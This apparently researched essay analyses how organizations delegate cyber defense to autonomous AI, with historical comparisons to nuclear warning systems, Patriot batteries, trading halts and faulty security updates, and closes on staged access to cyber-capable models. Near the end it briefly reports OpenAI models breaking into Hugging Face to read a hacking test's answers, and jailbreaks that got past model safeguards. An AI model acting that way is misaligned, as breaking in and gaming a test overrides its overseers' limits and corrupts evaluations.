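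The security dilemma, a concept from international relations, fits less well. A country that arms to protect itself can frighten its neighbors because it could use many of the same weapons to attack them. The neighbors then arm too, leaving everyone less secure. A company that isolates its own servers threatens neither its attackers nor its competitors. Competitors suffer only if the attackers move on to them, and those attackers were already hostile. The concept would fit better if companies began striking back at other people's machines.

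### Sellers, boards and blame

Companies also face pressures to delegate that are unrelated to where attackers go next, including pressure from firms that sell automated defenses. Absolute Security's *The State of Enterprise Cyber Resilience Research Series* uses a survey of 1,000 security chiefs to examine why defense "can no longer be manual", so it assumes from the start that automation is necessary. Kai, a firm that sells automatic repair of vulnerabilities, surveyed 500 security chiefs and found that 63% thought attackers had the advantage and 18% thought defenders did, according to THE Journal's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*. Kai attributes the imbalance to speed. A survey of opinions cannot establish that, but executives who read it learn that most of their peers feel they are behind.

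Buyers often don't check what sellers tell them. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found that 47% of respondents trusted vendors to manage their own AI risks without an audit, up from 27% a year earlier, though respondents also reported growing shortcomings in AI. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), executives and managers report more use of every kind of AI than the people who use the tools do, which the report suggests may mean they are more susceptible to hype. This suggestion is inconvenient for Darktrace, which sells AI defenses itself.

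Boards are paying more attention to security and funding it, according to Help Net Security's *Security work keeps expanding, even with AI in the mix*. In a BCG survey of about 300 security leaders, more than 80% were still increasing their budgets into 2027. EY found that 9% of senior security leaders devote at least a quarter of their security budget to AI, and expects this to reach 48% within two years. A security chief who has spent a quarter of the budget on AI will want to show results. The chief can easily report hours saved to the board, but may not learn for months about attacks that the AI wrongly dismissed.

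The metrics that companies track make this worse. In Bromiley's survey, 45% of practitioners said their organizations tracked time and cost savings from AI, but only 37% said they tracked precision, the share of the AI's alerts that are real. A company has to compare precision with its action threshold. Only 25% said they tracked the share of real threats that the AI caught. Among organizations that track neither precision nor the share of threats caught, some use AI only for advice, which is fairly harmless. But any that let AI contain attacks lack the evidence to tell whether it is ready, so they are delegating prematurely.

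Blame could also push managers to delegate too early. Suppose a company loses as much from wrongly isolating a computer as from responding late to an attack, so it should isolate the computer when the chance of an attack exceeds 50%. If the security chief expects ten times as much blame for a breach as for an outage, her personal threshold is about 9%. She can defend an outage by pointing out that the vendor recommended automatic containment, and official advice to authorize containment in advance would strengthen that defense. But blame can also hold managers back, because an outage is visible and has an obvious cause, while nobody can be sure that an automated system prevented a breach. A chief who expects ten times as much blame for an outage as for a breach has a threshold of about 91%, and will keep requiring human approval long after the company would do better without it.

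Organizations more consistently delegate too early when the harm from accidents falls on customers. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), an article sponsored by the automation firm Tines, describes a hypothetical case of suspicious activity on an account that a company uses to process payments. An AI agent could correctly detect that an intruder has taken over the account, but disabling it could still stop customers from paying. The agent's risk score doesn't show whether disabling the account would pause a background task or halt every sale.

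Suppose that delegation saves a company $1.5 million in attack losses but causes $2 million in accident losses, half of which fall on its customers. The company gains $500,000 by delegating, but the company and its customers together lose $500,000. This does not depend on the dilemma, because it happens even if no attacker moves to another firm. Delay can also harm customers, which can bias the company toward delegating too late.

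### How many organizations have delegated

Most of the available figures suggest that organizations resist these pressures, which would reduce their effect. But nearly all the figures come from surveys that vendors ran or sponsored. Vendors benefit from making autonomy look popular, but also from making the remaining distrust look like a problem their product can solve.

| Survey | Respondents | Share that allows unattended action |
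|---|---|---|
| Kai, in THE Journal | 500 security chiefs at large companies | 32% allow automated remediation without human approval |
| Darktrace | Security professionals in several roles | 14% let AI act independently in their SOC, including some remediation |
| Bromiley, for the training organization SANS | 536 IT and security professionals | 7% of those using AI call their deployment fully autonomous |
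| Tines, in Cybersecurity Dive | 70 security leaders and practitioners | 9% describe heavy integration, with autonomy over some decisions |

Kai's figure of 32% is the highest, partly because it concerns vulnerability management. It may include companies that let software install a routine patch but would never let it isolate a server. Kai also surveyed only security chiefs. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of security chiefs said AI could act independently in their SOC, compared with 9% of threat analysts. The analysts may work at different companies, but they are more likely to know what happens when an alert comes in.

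In Darktrace's survey, 70% of respondents required human approval before AI could act, and 74% were limiting its autonomy until they could better understand its output. In Kai's survey of security chiefs, 52% cited distrust of automated decisions as a barrier to more automation, 43% cited governance and compliance, and 38% cited skills gaps, according to SecurityInfoWatch. These shares total more than 100%, so some respondents cited more than one barrier, and distrust may not have been the main one for everyone who cited it.

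The surveys may understate how much authority machines have. A company with Microsoft's Defender on its default settings already lets software remove files and contain attacks without approval. Its security chief might think of this as antivirus software rather than AI, and report in a survey that AI acts only with human approval. The surveys are therefore better evidence about newer AI tools than about defensive autonomy as a whole.

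Researchers build defensive agents with similar caution. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) classified 47 offensive and 35 defensive systems from the research literature. Of the offensive systems, 39 (83%) could carry out their whole task with little or no human involvement, but only 5 (14%) of the defensive ones could. The survey also counts all of the offensive systems and 85.7% of the defensive ones as able to execute some actions, but that category includes assistants that work alongside a person and agents that need approval for critical steps.

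Shahriar and colleagues attribute the difference to deliberate restraint as well as technical ability. An offensive agent often works in a sealed test environment, where a mistake does little harm. A defensive agent that disconnects the wrong machine can interrupt a business. Even the few fully autonomous defensive systems may not control a network, since one of the paper's examples helps analyze threat intelligence. These systems are research designs, however, so their number is weak evidence of what companies have installed.

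Surveys suggest that organizations plan to give AI more autonomy. In the Tines survey, 91% intended to do so in 2027. But the sample was only 70 people, and a company that moves from letting AI advise to letting it act after approval would count as increasing autonomy. Kai's larger survey suggests a slower change. In it, 35% of security chiefs describe their vulnerability management as mostly or primarily machine-led, and respondents expect that share to reach 45% in the next 12 to 18 months.

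Support for delegating security work to AI also exceeds readiness to do it. In a survey reported by CIO Influence, 77% of security professionals were at least somewhat comfortable with AI acting without human oversight. Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026) found that 84% of 100 security leaders thought AI agents should do first-level SOC work (the initial sorting of alerts), but only 22% were ready to automate it fully. This gap could equally reflect good judgment, given how many real attacks the language models in Canale's simulation dismissed, though vendors present it as a lack of trust to overcome.

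Some of the caution is indecision. Axios found security leaders who could not decide what to buy. Nicole Carignan of Darktrace said many of them were stuck on what counts as an AI risk and how to deploy the technology responsibly. Sherrod DeGrippo of Palo Alto Networks heard companies struggling with what agents should be allowed to do and who would be accountable. Both work for vendors with a commercial interest in these companies reaching a decision. Indecision prevents premature autonomy for a while, but a company that hasn't answered any of these questions may answer them badly in the week after a breach.

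The conditions companies set for further delegation are more worrying. More than half of Kai's respondents said better explanations and audit records would increase their confidence in automated remediation. Audit records help staff find mistakes afterwards, but a convincing explanation doesn't show that a decision is right. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's plausible reasons missed more malicious emails. If vendors improve the explanations faster than the decisions, companies could become less cautious without learning how often the machine is wrong.

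So far, only a minority of organizations deploy these systems anyway. Most still require approval for the actions that could do the most harm, and their plans suggest gradual change.

### What could block a return

Switching autonomy off is technically easy. Darktrace, for example, lets customers choose between autonomous response and a "human confirmation mode" for particular devices, types of device or parts of a network. Nothing in the two-firm game makes delegation permanent either. A firm that returns to human approval while the other keeps delegating pays $7 million instead of $6 million, but the extra $1 million equals what it gained by delegating, and both firms would go back if the attackers disappeared.

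Staff are the most obvious thing a company could lose by delegating and be slow to recover. In Canale's simulation, a language model cut the reviews people had to do from 76 a day to 6. If each review takes half an hour, the daily work falls from 38 hours to 3. A company that cut its team from five analysts to one would have to hire four people, during a worldwide shortage of cybersecurity staff, before it could return to having people do the reviews.

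Suppose that an autonomous system turns out to cost $1 million a year more than human approval did, and that rebuilding the team of analysts would cost $3 million. Switching back would take three years to pay for itself, so a manager who plans only two years ahead would keep the autonomous system. A manager who had kept the analysts would switch back at once. How hard it is to reverse the decision therefore depends largely on what a company does with the time it saves. In Bromiley's survey, 44% of the practitioners whose jobs had changed said that AI had taken over routine tasks and left them more strategic work. These practitioners are still employed and could return to reviewing alerts if they stay in practice.

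Analysts who keep their jobs may still lose their skills. One of Bromiley's respondents described treating AI as a "digital intern" and checking its work, because a team that stopped using its own skills would lack them when the AI failed. This is one person's warning, from a team that still checks, and it doesn't show that anyone has lost skills. But it is plausible, since deciding whether a login is suspicious takes practice. Junior analysts may be affected most, because beginners learn on the routine alerts that companies automate first.

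Companies can also lose their older tools. The share of Bromiley's respondents who expected AI to replace existing monitoring and response software rose from 13% in 2025 to 22% in 2026. If a company cancels the software its analysts used to search logs and isolate machines, the analysts may have no practical way to do that work without the agent.

Alert volume is less of an obstacle to restoring human approval than is often suggested. Nine people at the supercomputing center could not read tens of thousands of alerts a day, whether or not machines were allowed to contain anything, but a company can let software sort the alerts and ask a person to approve only the containments. Canale's autonomous system took 16 actions a day, which one analyst could review in eight hours at half an hour each. The company would still need somebody on duty at night, and that person would not see attacks that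 the software had dismissed.

AT&T Cybersecurity describes an incident that shows how a company might reconsider delegating to automation. The security product SentinelOne stopped a program on a customer's server because it mistook the program for malware. The next morning the customer complained that its business depended on the program, which had been running on the server for months, and asked why the product had suddenly blocked it. AT&T uses the case to argue for human response. The customer could have required human approval for that one server and left the rest automated. Outside analysts were already watching its alerts, so it would not have needed to rebuild a SOC first.

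## Earlier cases of handing defense to machines under time pressure

A company can fairly easily take back a machine's authority over one server, but it is less clear whether a whole field can do the same. Armies, stock exchanges and antivirus companies have all given machines more authority because people seemed too slow, and some later limited that authority. The cases differ in what left people less time to decide, what they delegated, what went wrong and how much authority they took back.

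### Nuclear warning in the United States

A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine much less. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites eventually gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning, but an earlier system for detecting submarine missiles gave only three to seven. Because warning times were so short, some planners considered launch on warning, which means firing missiles in response to an alarm, before any enemy warhead has landed.

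The United States kept that decision with the president and let duty officers take smaller steps under standing orders. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, describes three levels of conference call between command posts, each with more senior people than the last. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine calls at the lowest level and 147 about possible threats, about seven a day in all. Four alarms reached the second level, and none reached the third, which would have brought in the president.

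On November 9, 1979, test data simulating a Soviet attack got into the live system at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. According to Robert Gates's later account, which the National Security Archive quotes, an aide phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and reported 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when the aide phoned again to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

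A failing 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. On June 3, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two missiles and then 200. Within about two minutes, the duty officer had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, the false warnings reappeared, and the crews started their engines again.

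Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the false alarms to Carter in a 1980 memo, the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert*. He wrote that Strategic Air Command took precautions such as starting bomber engines even when it knew the data were ambiguous, so that the bombers would survive if the attack was real. Starting an engine resembles placing a short hold on a suspicious computer, since both are quick and easy to undo and give people time to find out more. Hart and Goldwater considered the precautions prudent, but the command still narrowed the duty officer's instructions. He had been told to alert the crews at any sign of attack, but now, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. NORAD also changed its test message so that it no longer resembled a warning. False alarms were still occurring when congressional auditors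 testified about the system a few years later, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

Brown and the two senators thought the human safeguards had worked, but Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, is less convinced in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). Staff at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the June 3 data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing. Yet the alert lasted more than half an hour, officers raised it to the second level, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because the procedure required it. Podvig thinks people followed the checklists over their own judgment, and that having a human in the loop guarantees little. He adds that a phone call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if the screen had shown an AI system's assessment that nobody there could explain.

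### The Soviet side and Perimeter

Soviet leaders had even less time. Their radars gave perhaps 15 minutes of warning, and they brought new satellites into service in the early 1980s to extend this to about 30 (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). But Podvig (2025) argues in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet leaders didn't plan to rely on launch on warning. After an alarm, they could issue a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but launched nothing. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to fire.

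They could wait because they expected enough missiles to survive. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. This made *L*, the harm from waiting, small compared with *F*, the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake, which raised the action threshold. If a mistaken launch is a hundred times as bad as a delay, the threshold is 99%.

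Some of the people involved remembered Soviet launch plans differently. In interviews collected in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), the missile engineer Viktor Surikov said that the Soviet Union planned to strike first in a crisis because informed leaders doubted that their forces could survive an attack. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, denied any plan to strike first but said the aim was to launch as soon as the other side did. He thought the leaders could spend more than ten minutes deciding, because radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact and an order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites. In all of these accounts, people would ordinarily have made the decision to launch.

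The best-known Soviet false alarm came on September 26, 1983, when the new satellite system reported five American missiles. Forden and colleagues think high clouds had reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. He later said the investigators had tried to blame him instead of admitting that flawed equipment had been rushed into service. Podvig thinks the danger has been somewhat exaggerated, because the General Staff would probably have recognized the mistake anyway and could at most have issued the preliminary command.

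Podvig also describes a lesser-known error from the mid-1970s, when a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centers an automatic order to go on alert. Only one obeyed, because the officers at the others recognized that the order was a mistake. If the same program had been running every center, they would probably all have responded the same way.

The Soviet Union came closest to delegating the launch itself with Perimeter, a system of rockets that would transmit launch orders to missile silos if an attack had destroyed the usual communications. Whether it could act without people is disputed. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead. Korobushin had said much the same in a 1992 interview reported in Hines and colleagues. He said that sensors for light, radioactivity and pressure would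 trigger the rockets without anyone pushing a button, though the system would be switched on only in a crisis. But Surikov, who said he and his staff had designed the trigger, told the interviewers in 1993 that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's own advice, and that it "was never realized".

A 1985 document supports Surikov. In it, a senior party official complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had not received enough attention, which would be odd if the system already existed. Podvig, who reported the complaint in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), concludes that Perimeter never operated in an automatic mode and that somebody in a surviving command post would still have had to assess the situation. That seems the best reading of the evidence, although only Russian archives could settle it.

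Perimeter may even have reduced the pressure to decide quickly. Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* quotes an account in which two Russians familiar with the system said it was meant to restrain their own side's "hotheads". A leader who knew that retaliation was certain had less reason to launch on an uncertain alarm. Good backups similarly let a company wait before acting on a suspected attack.

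### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot, a US Army air defense system, tracks and classifies objects in the sky and can fire at them automatically. On the night of March 22, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. A British defense minister told Parliament that the battery mistook the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and was following its rules for self-defense (Caplin, 2004). On April 2, Patriots also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004).

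A battery's crew has very little time to respond to an incoming missile, and the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but this referred to its communications, and people made the decision to fire. They had delegated the classification of the target to the machine and had little with which to check it, since the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the battery that fired on the F/A-18 was set to fire automatically when its crew made the launchers ready, and it did so without an order to fire.

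The Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, as intended, and the official US inquiry called them a "substantial success", according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. But they faced the same base-rate problem as defenses for computer networks, because the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during the invasion, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. If a system mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would make about four mistakes, almost half the number of missiles the Patriots stopped. The real ratio was lower because many flights never came near a Patriot.

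SpaceNews reports that the inquiry, by a task force of the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board (2005), found that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have had a greater role in choosing targets. Poor identification of friendly aircraft was an old problem, and Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force as "puzzled" that it had never led to a robust fix. The US Army owned every American battery and could have changed its rules at any time, but it had not done so even though it knew about the weakness.

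### Trading programs and circuit breakers

In the stock market, competition shortened the time traders had to decide. A firm that reacts to a price change a few thousandths of a second late gets a worse deal, so traders let programs buy and sell without human approval. Many of these programs also protect their owners by withdrawing from the market when prices move unusually, though this is not defense in the usual sense.

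That protection made the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. A large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its selling speed to trading volume but not to price. Faster programs bought the contracts and traded them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster still. As prices dropped, many automated traders stopped buying. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points at its lowest, and shares in some large companies briefly traded for a cent. The fall in futures ended after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, and share prices recovered soon afterward.

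On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. It had updated its software in time for a new trading program that the New York Stock Exchange was starting that morning, but a technician had not copied the new code to one of eight servers. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, that server began running an old function, unused for years, which turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Employees trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the losses worse. Staff could intervene throughout, but they didn't understand the fault well enough to do it safely.

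After the crash of 1987, US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a steep fall. The 2010 crash didn't trigger them. Regulators then approved trading pauses for individual stocks, and in 2013 replaced these with moving limits on the prices at which each stock can trade. They also lowered the market-wide thresholds, so a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index now stops trading for 15 minutes. A separate rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for violating it.

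Trading remained automated, but the regulators added a simple rule that automatically pauses it for a few minutes to give people time to think. No trader can switch the rule off. The pauses can also cause trouble. In August 2015, nearly 1,300 of them in one day made it harder to price some funds. China suspended its new market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 after four trading days because it seemed to encourage investors to sell before trading stopped. In the United States, the market-wide breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, and the market reopened each time.

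### Security updates that disabled computers

Antivirus companies send out new detection rules at least daily, because new malicious software appears constantly and customers want protection before it reaches them. Most customers let these updates install automatically, and so delegate a decision to the vendor as well as to a machine.

On April 21, 2010, McAfee released an antivirus update that misidentified an essential Windows XP file as a virus. The program quarantined the file, and computers lost their network connections or kept restarting. McAfee said the fault affected less than half of one percent of its business customers, but it did not publish the number of machines. At the University of Michigan's medical school, about 8,000 of 25,000 computers reportedly crashed. McAfee promised to do more testing of updates that affect critical system files and to create a list of such files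 to protect against false alarms.

The CrowdStrike failure of July 19, 2024, was much larger. Microsoft estimated that it disabled 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, Windows crashed because a new detection rule looked for a 21st item of data where the program supplied only 20. The software hadn't mistaken anything for an attack. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, the affected computers crashed too quickly to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand, which took some companies days.

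Some customers had tried to protect themselves by running an older version of the program, but that choice didn't apply to detection rules, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once. Afterward, the company began releasing the rules in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. Microsoft has since required security vendors in its partner program to release updates gradually.

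If CrowdStrike had first sent the rule to 1% of those 8.5 million computers, it might have disabled about 85,000. The other 99% would have waited perhaps an hour for the new protection. That delay would matter little for most rules, but a worm like SQL Slammer would reach every vulnerable machine in the meantime. The industry could have learned to release updates in stages from McAfee's failure 14 years earlier. CrowdStrike almost certainly knew about that failure, because George Kurtz, who ran the company in 2024, had been McAfee's chief technology officer in 2010.

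### What slowed each ratchet

| Case | What changed | Who could make the change |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear warning | Duty officers usually check the sensors before alerting bomber crews | Military commanders |
| Perimeter | The automatic trigger apparently never came into use | A few Soviet leaders |
| Patriot | An inquiry called for crews to have more say over targets | The US Army |
| Stock trading | Automatic pauses, price limits and controls on brokers' orders | The SEC and the exchanges |
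| Security updates | Staged releases and more control for customers | Each vendor, and Microsoft for its partners |

In these cases, handing work to machines was easier to slow than to reverse. People never took the whole job back. Trading programs still trade, and antivirus software still updates itself. Where the changes took effect, they reduced the harm a machine could do before somebody noticed.

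A shared regulator explains much of what happened in finance but little elsewhere. Visible accidents came before most of the changes but were not always enough to prompt change, since CrowdStrike repeated much of McAfee's mistake. It helped when one person or organization could change the rules for everyone, as Akhromeev apparently did and as CrowdStrike did for its customers. Five cases are too few to separate these influences with much confidence.

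There is less evidence that the restraint came from the United States and the Soviet Union's shared interest in avoiding an accidental war. Each side developed its safeguards for its own reasons, and when the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained about the 1979 alarm, Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". The restraint may also not last. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that missiles are on their way, although Podvig suspects that the basic procedures haven't changed.

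These five cases are a poor sample because they are famous mostly for something that went wrong or nearly did. They leave out machines that have acted alone for decades without trouble, such as the bank software that blocks suspicious card payments every day. An accident can also be a reason to give a machine more authority. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of their collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the system.

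Famous accidents are also the most likely to lead to inquiries and new rules, so these cases may overstate how often people limit a machine's authority after a mistake.

### How far the comparison holds for cyber defense

The comparison with an arms race is weakest in assuming that both sides want to avoid mistakes. Soviet and American leaders would both have suffered from a nuclear false alarm. A criminal who breaks into a company gains if the company's defenses disconnect the wrong server, and may try to cause this, as Enriquez did in the test that made Microsoft's Defender disable every account. Attackers therefore have no reason to join an agreement to slow down. Defenders do share interests, and in this they resemble stockbrokers more than rival nuclear powers. Unlike defenders, however, stockbrokers have a regulator that can impose the same pause on every competitor.

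Most companies have no such regulator for their cyber defenses, so many thousands of them set their own rules. In race models, restraint gets harder as the number of competitors grows. But far fewer companies make the software. If Microsoft changed a default setting in Defender, it would change how much machines are allowed to do on their own at a great many companies at once, much as CrowdStrike's staged releases did. Having few vendors makes restraint easier to arrange, but it also allows one faulty update to disable millions of computers.

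Restraint is in one way harder in cyber defense than it was at NORAD, because real attacks are constant. NORAD's officers could dismiss thousands of alarms without missing an attack, since none came. A company that always waits before responding to an alarm will eventually wait during a real intrusion, and its managers may then be less willing to wait again.

The same attacks provide evidence that NORAD never had, since it could not measure how often its system would detect a real Soviet strike. Figures from the supercomputing center that Yang and colleagues studied imply roughly 2 to 13 alerts a day related to successful attacks. A SOC with that much experience can measure an agent's mistakes in shadow mode, rather than guess at them as Perimeter's designers had to, and extend the agent's authority one action at a time.

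Most defensive actions, unlike a nuclear launch, are also reversible. Isolating a laptop is closer to starting a bomber's engines. The US military continued to let duty officers order that step even after two false alarms in four days. The case for copying nuclear restraint is therefore weaker for ordinary containment, but much stronger for actions such as wiping disks or revoking every password in a company. Even an action that is reversible in principle can be hard to undo. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in little more than an hour, but technicians still had to go from machine to machine to repair them.

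Another disadvantage of small, reversible mistakes is that they attract little attention. The flash crash happened in public, and regulators had new rules within weeks, while a wrongly isolated server may leave only a log entry. Each mistake does less harm than in the famous cases, but a company may tolerate them for years without adding up the damage.

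## Slowing the spread of attack capability

Attackers have no reason to agree to a slower pace, but AI companies can try to delay attackers' access to their most capable models. If that works, a bank can keep requiring human approval for containment a few months longer. It can use that time to fix its software or test an autonomous agent in shadow mode.

### Access in stages

Under staged access, a company gives a new model to trusted users first and to everyone else later, often with some abilities blocked. Anthropic has done this since April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to the partners in Project Glasswing. It said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. For the models it sold to the public, Anthropic started a Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals work without some of the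 safeguards against hacking. OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers, governments and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

On June 9, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public as Claude Fable 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about hacking and pass them to an older, weaker model. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic reported that outside testers had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around all the safeguards, although AISI had made progress toward one in a short test.

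Within days, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals. Anthropic complied by switching them off for every customer (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic understood that officials knew of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it look for software flaws, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Customers got Fable 5 back on July 1, about three weeks later (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). In September Anthropic upgraded both models and kept the same division, with Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

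The Chinese company Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for a much shorter time. The model is open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and modify it. Z.ai first let selected security partners test it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company had planned to wait two weeks before publishing the model but released it on August 25, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

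Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They published this for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, met no refusals when they had GLM-5.3 attack web browsers. Even good safeguards would not last on a model that people can download, because users can remove them. The US government could get Fable 5 switched off, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

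### How much time this buys

In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. The estimate uses an index that Epoch AI compiles from about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two earlier open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

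Counting the days between two releases gives a shorter lag. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 20 weeks later. Fasano and colleagues consider both models strong at building complete exploits. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A model that nearly matches another on one test can still be further behind on an index of fifteen tests.

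Six to seven months is 26 to 30 weeks, much longer than Anthropic's two-week average for patching a serious flaw. But defenders also need time to find the flaws, and users need time to install the patches.

By convention, whoever finds a flaw waits about 45 days after the patch before publishing the details, so that users have time to update. Suppose that installation takes those 45 days. A flaw then needs a little over 8 weeks from report to installed patch. If defenders find flaws at a steady rate during a 28-week head start, they can deal in time with those they find in the first 19 or 20 weeks, or 70% of the total. For a head start of *T* weeks and a repair that takes *t* weeks to write and install, the share is:

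(*T* − *t*) / *T*

| Time to write the patch | Time to install it | Share fixed in time with a 28-week head start | Share with a 20-week head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 45 days | 70% | 58% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 31% | 4% |
| 5 months | 45 days | 0% | 0% |

Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by May probably belong in the bottom row, because maintainers had patched at most about 39% of them five months later. An organization that needs six months to install a patch also gets no benefit from a 28-week head start, even if the maintainer writes the patch in two weeks.

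The two-week average is the least reliable number in this calculation. Anthropic doesn't explain how it worked out the average, and maintainers had not yet patched most of the serious flaws it had reported. An average of finished repairs leaves out the slow ones. If maintainers patch five flaws after two weeks and another five after a year, the average in the third month is two weeks, but the eventual average is 27 weeks, nearly the whole head start.

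The length of the head start is uncertain too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that American companies often take months to release a finished model, while Chinese companies keep improving theirs, so the gap between public releases understates the gap in ability. But defenders' head start begins only when they get access to a model, so release dates are the right measure for them. A company's partners cannot use the months it spends testing a model in private.

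The estimates also describe a typical lag, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps of spring 2026. Ament and colleagues expected another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to appear in early November and thought it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Some attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model, because they can jailbreak a closed one or steal a vetted user's login.

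Attackers who have the model may not be able to use it well yet, which may give defenders some extra time. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who knew of no serious attack publicly tied to GLM-5.3 by October 6, six weeks after its release. That is weak evidence of safety, since victims often cannot tell which model attacked them. When the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed in July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, it did not know which model the agent ran on. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI models that had broken in to read the answers to a hacking test, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

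For a company that writes no software, the best use of the time may be to test its defenses. The shadow-mode test described earlier could take as little as 19 days, so even under the shortest of these estimates, the company would have time to find out whether to trust an agent to isolate single machines.

### Organizations left out

Organizations outside Project Glasswing benefit when a partner fixes software they use, but they could not search their own programs with Mythos Preview. For many of them, GLM-5.3 was the first model this strong that they could use without cyber safeguards. Attackers got it the same day, so these organizations had no head start in finding flaws in their own code.

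Anthropic chose partners whose software many others depend on, which is a sensible way to protect the most people with a small program. That choice does little for a hospital with a custom scheduling system that only its own staff maintain. The hospital could apply for verified access, but someone there would have to know about the program and learn to use the tools. A developer who writes as jyn says Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar program, have done a lot of good, but notes that both companies went on to sell them as products.

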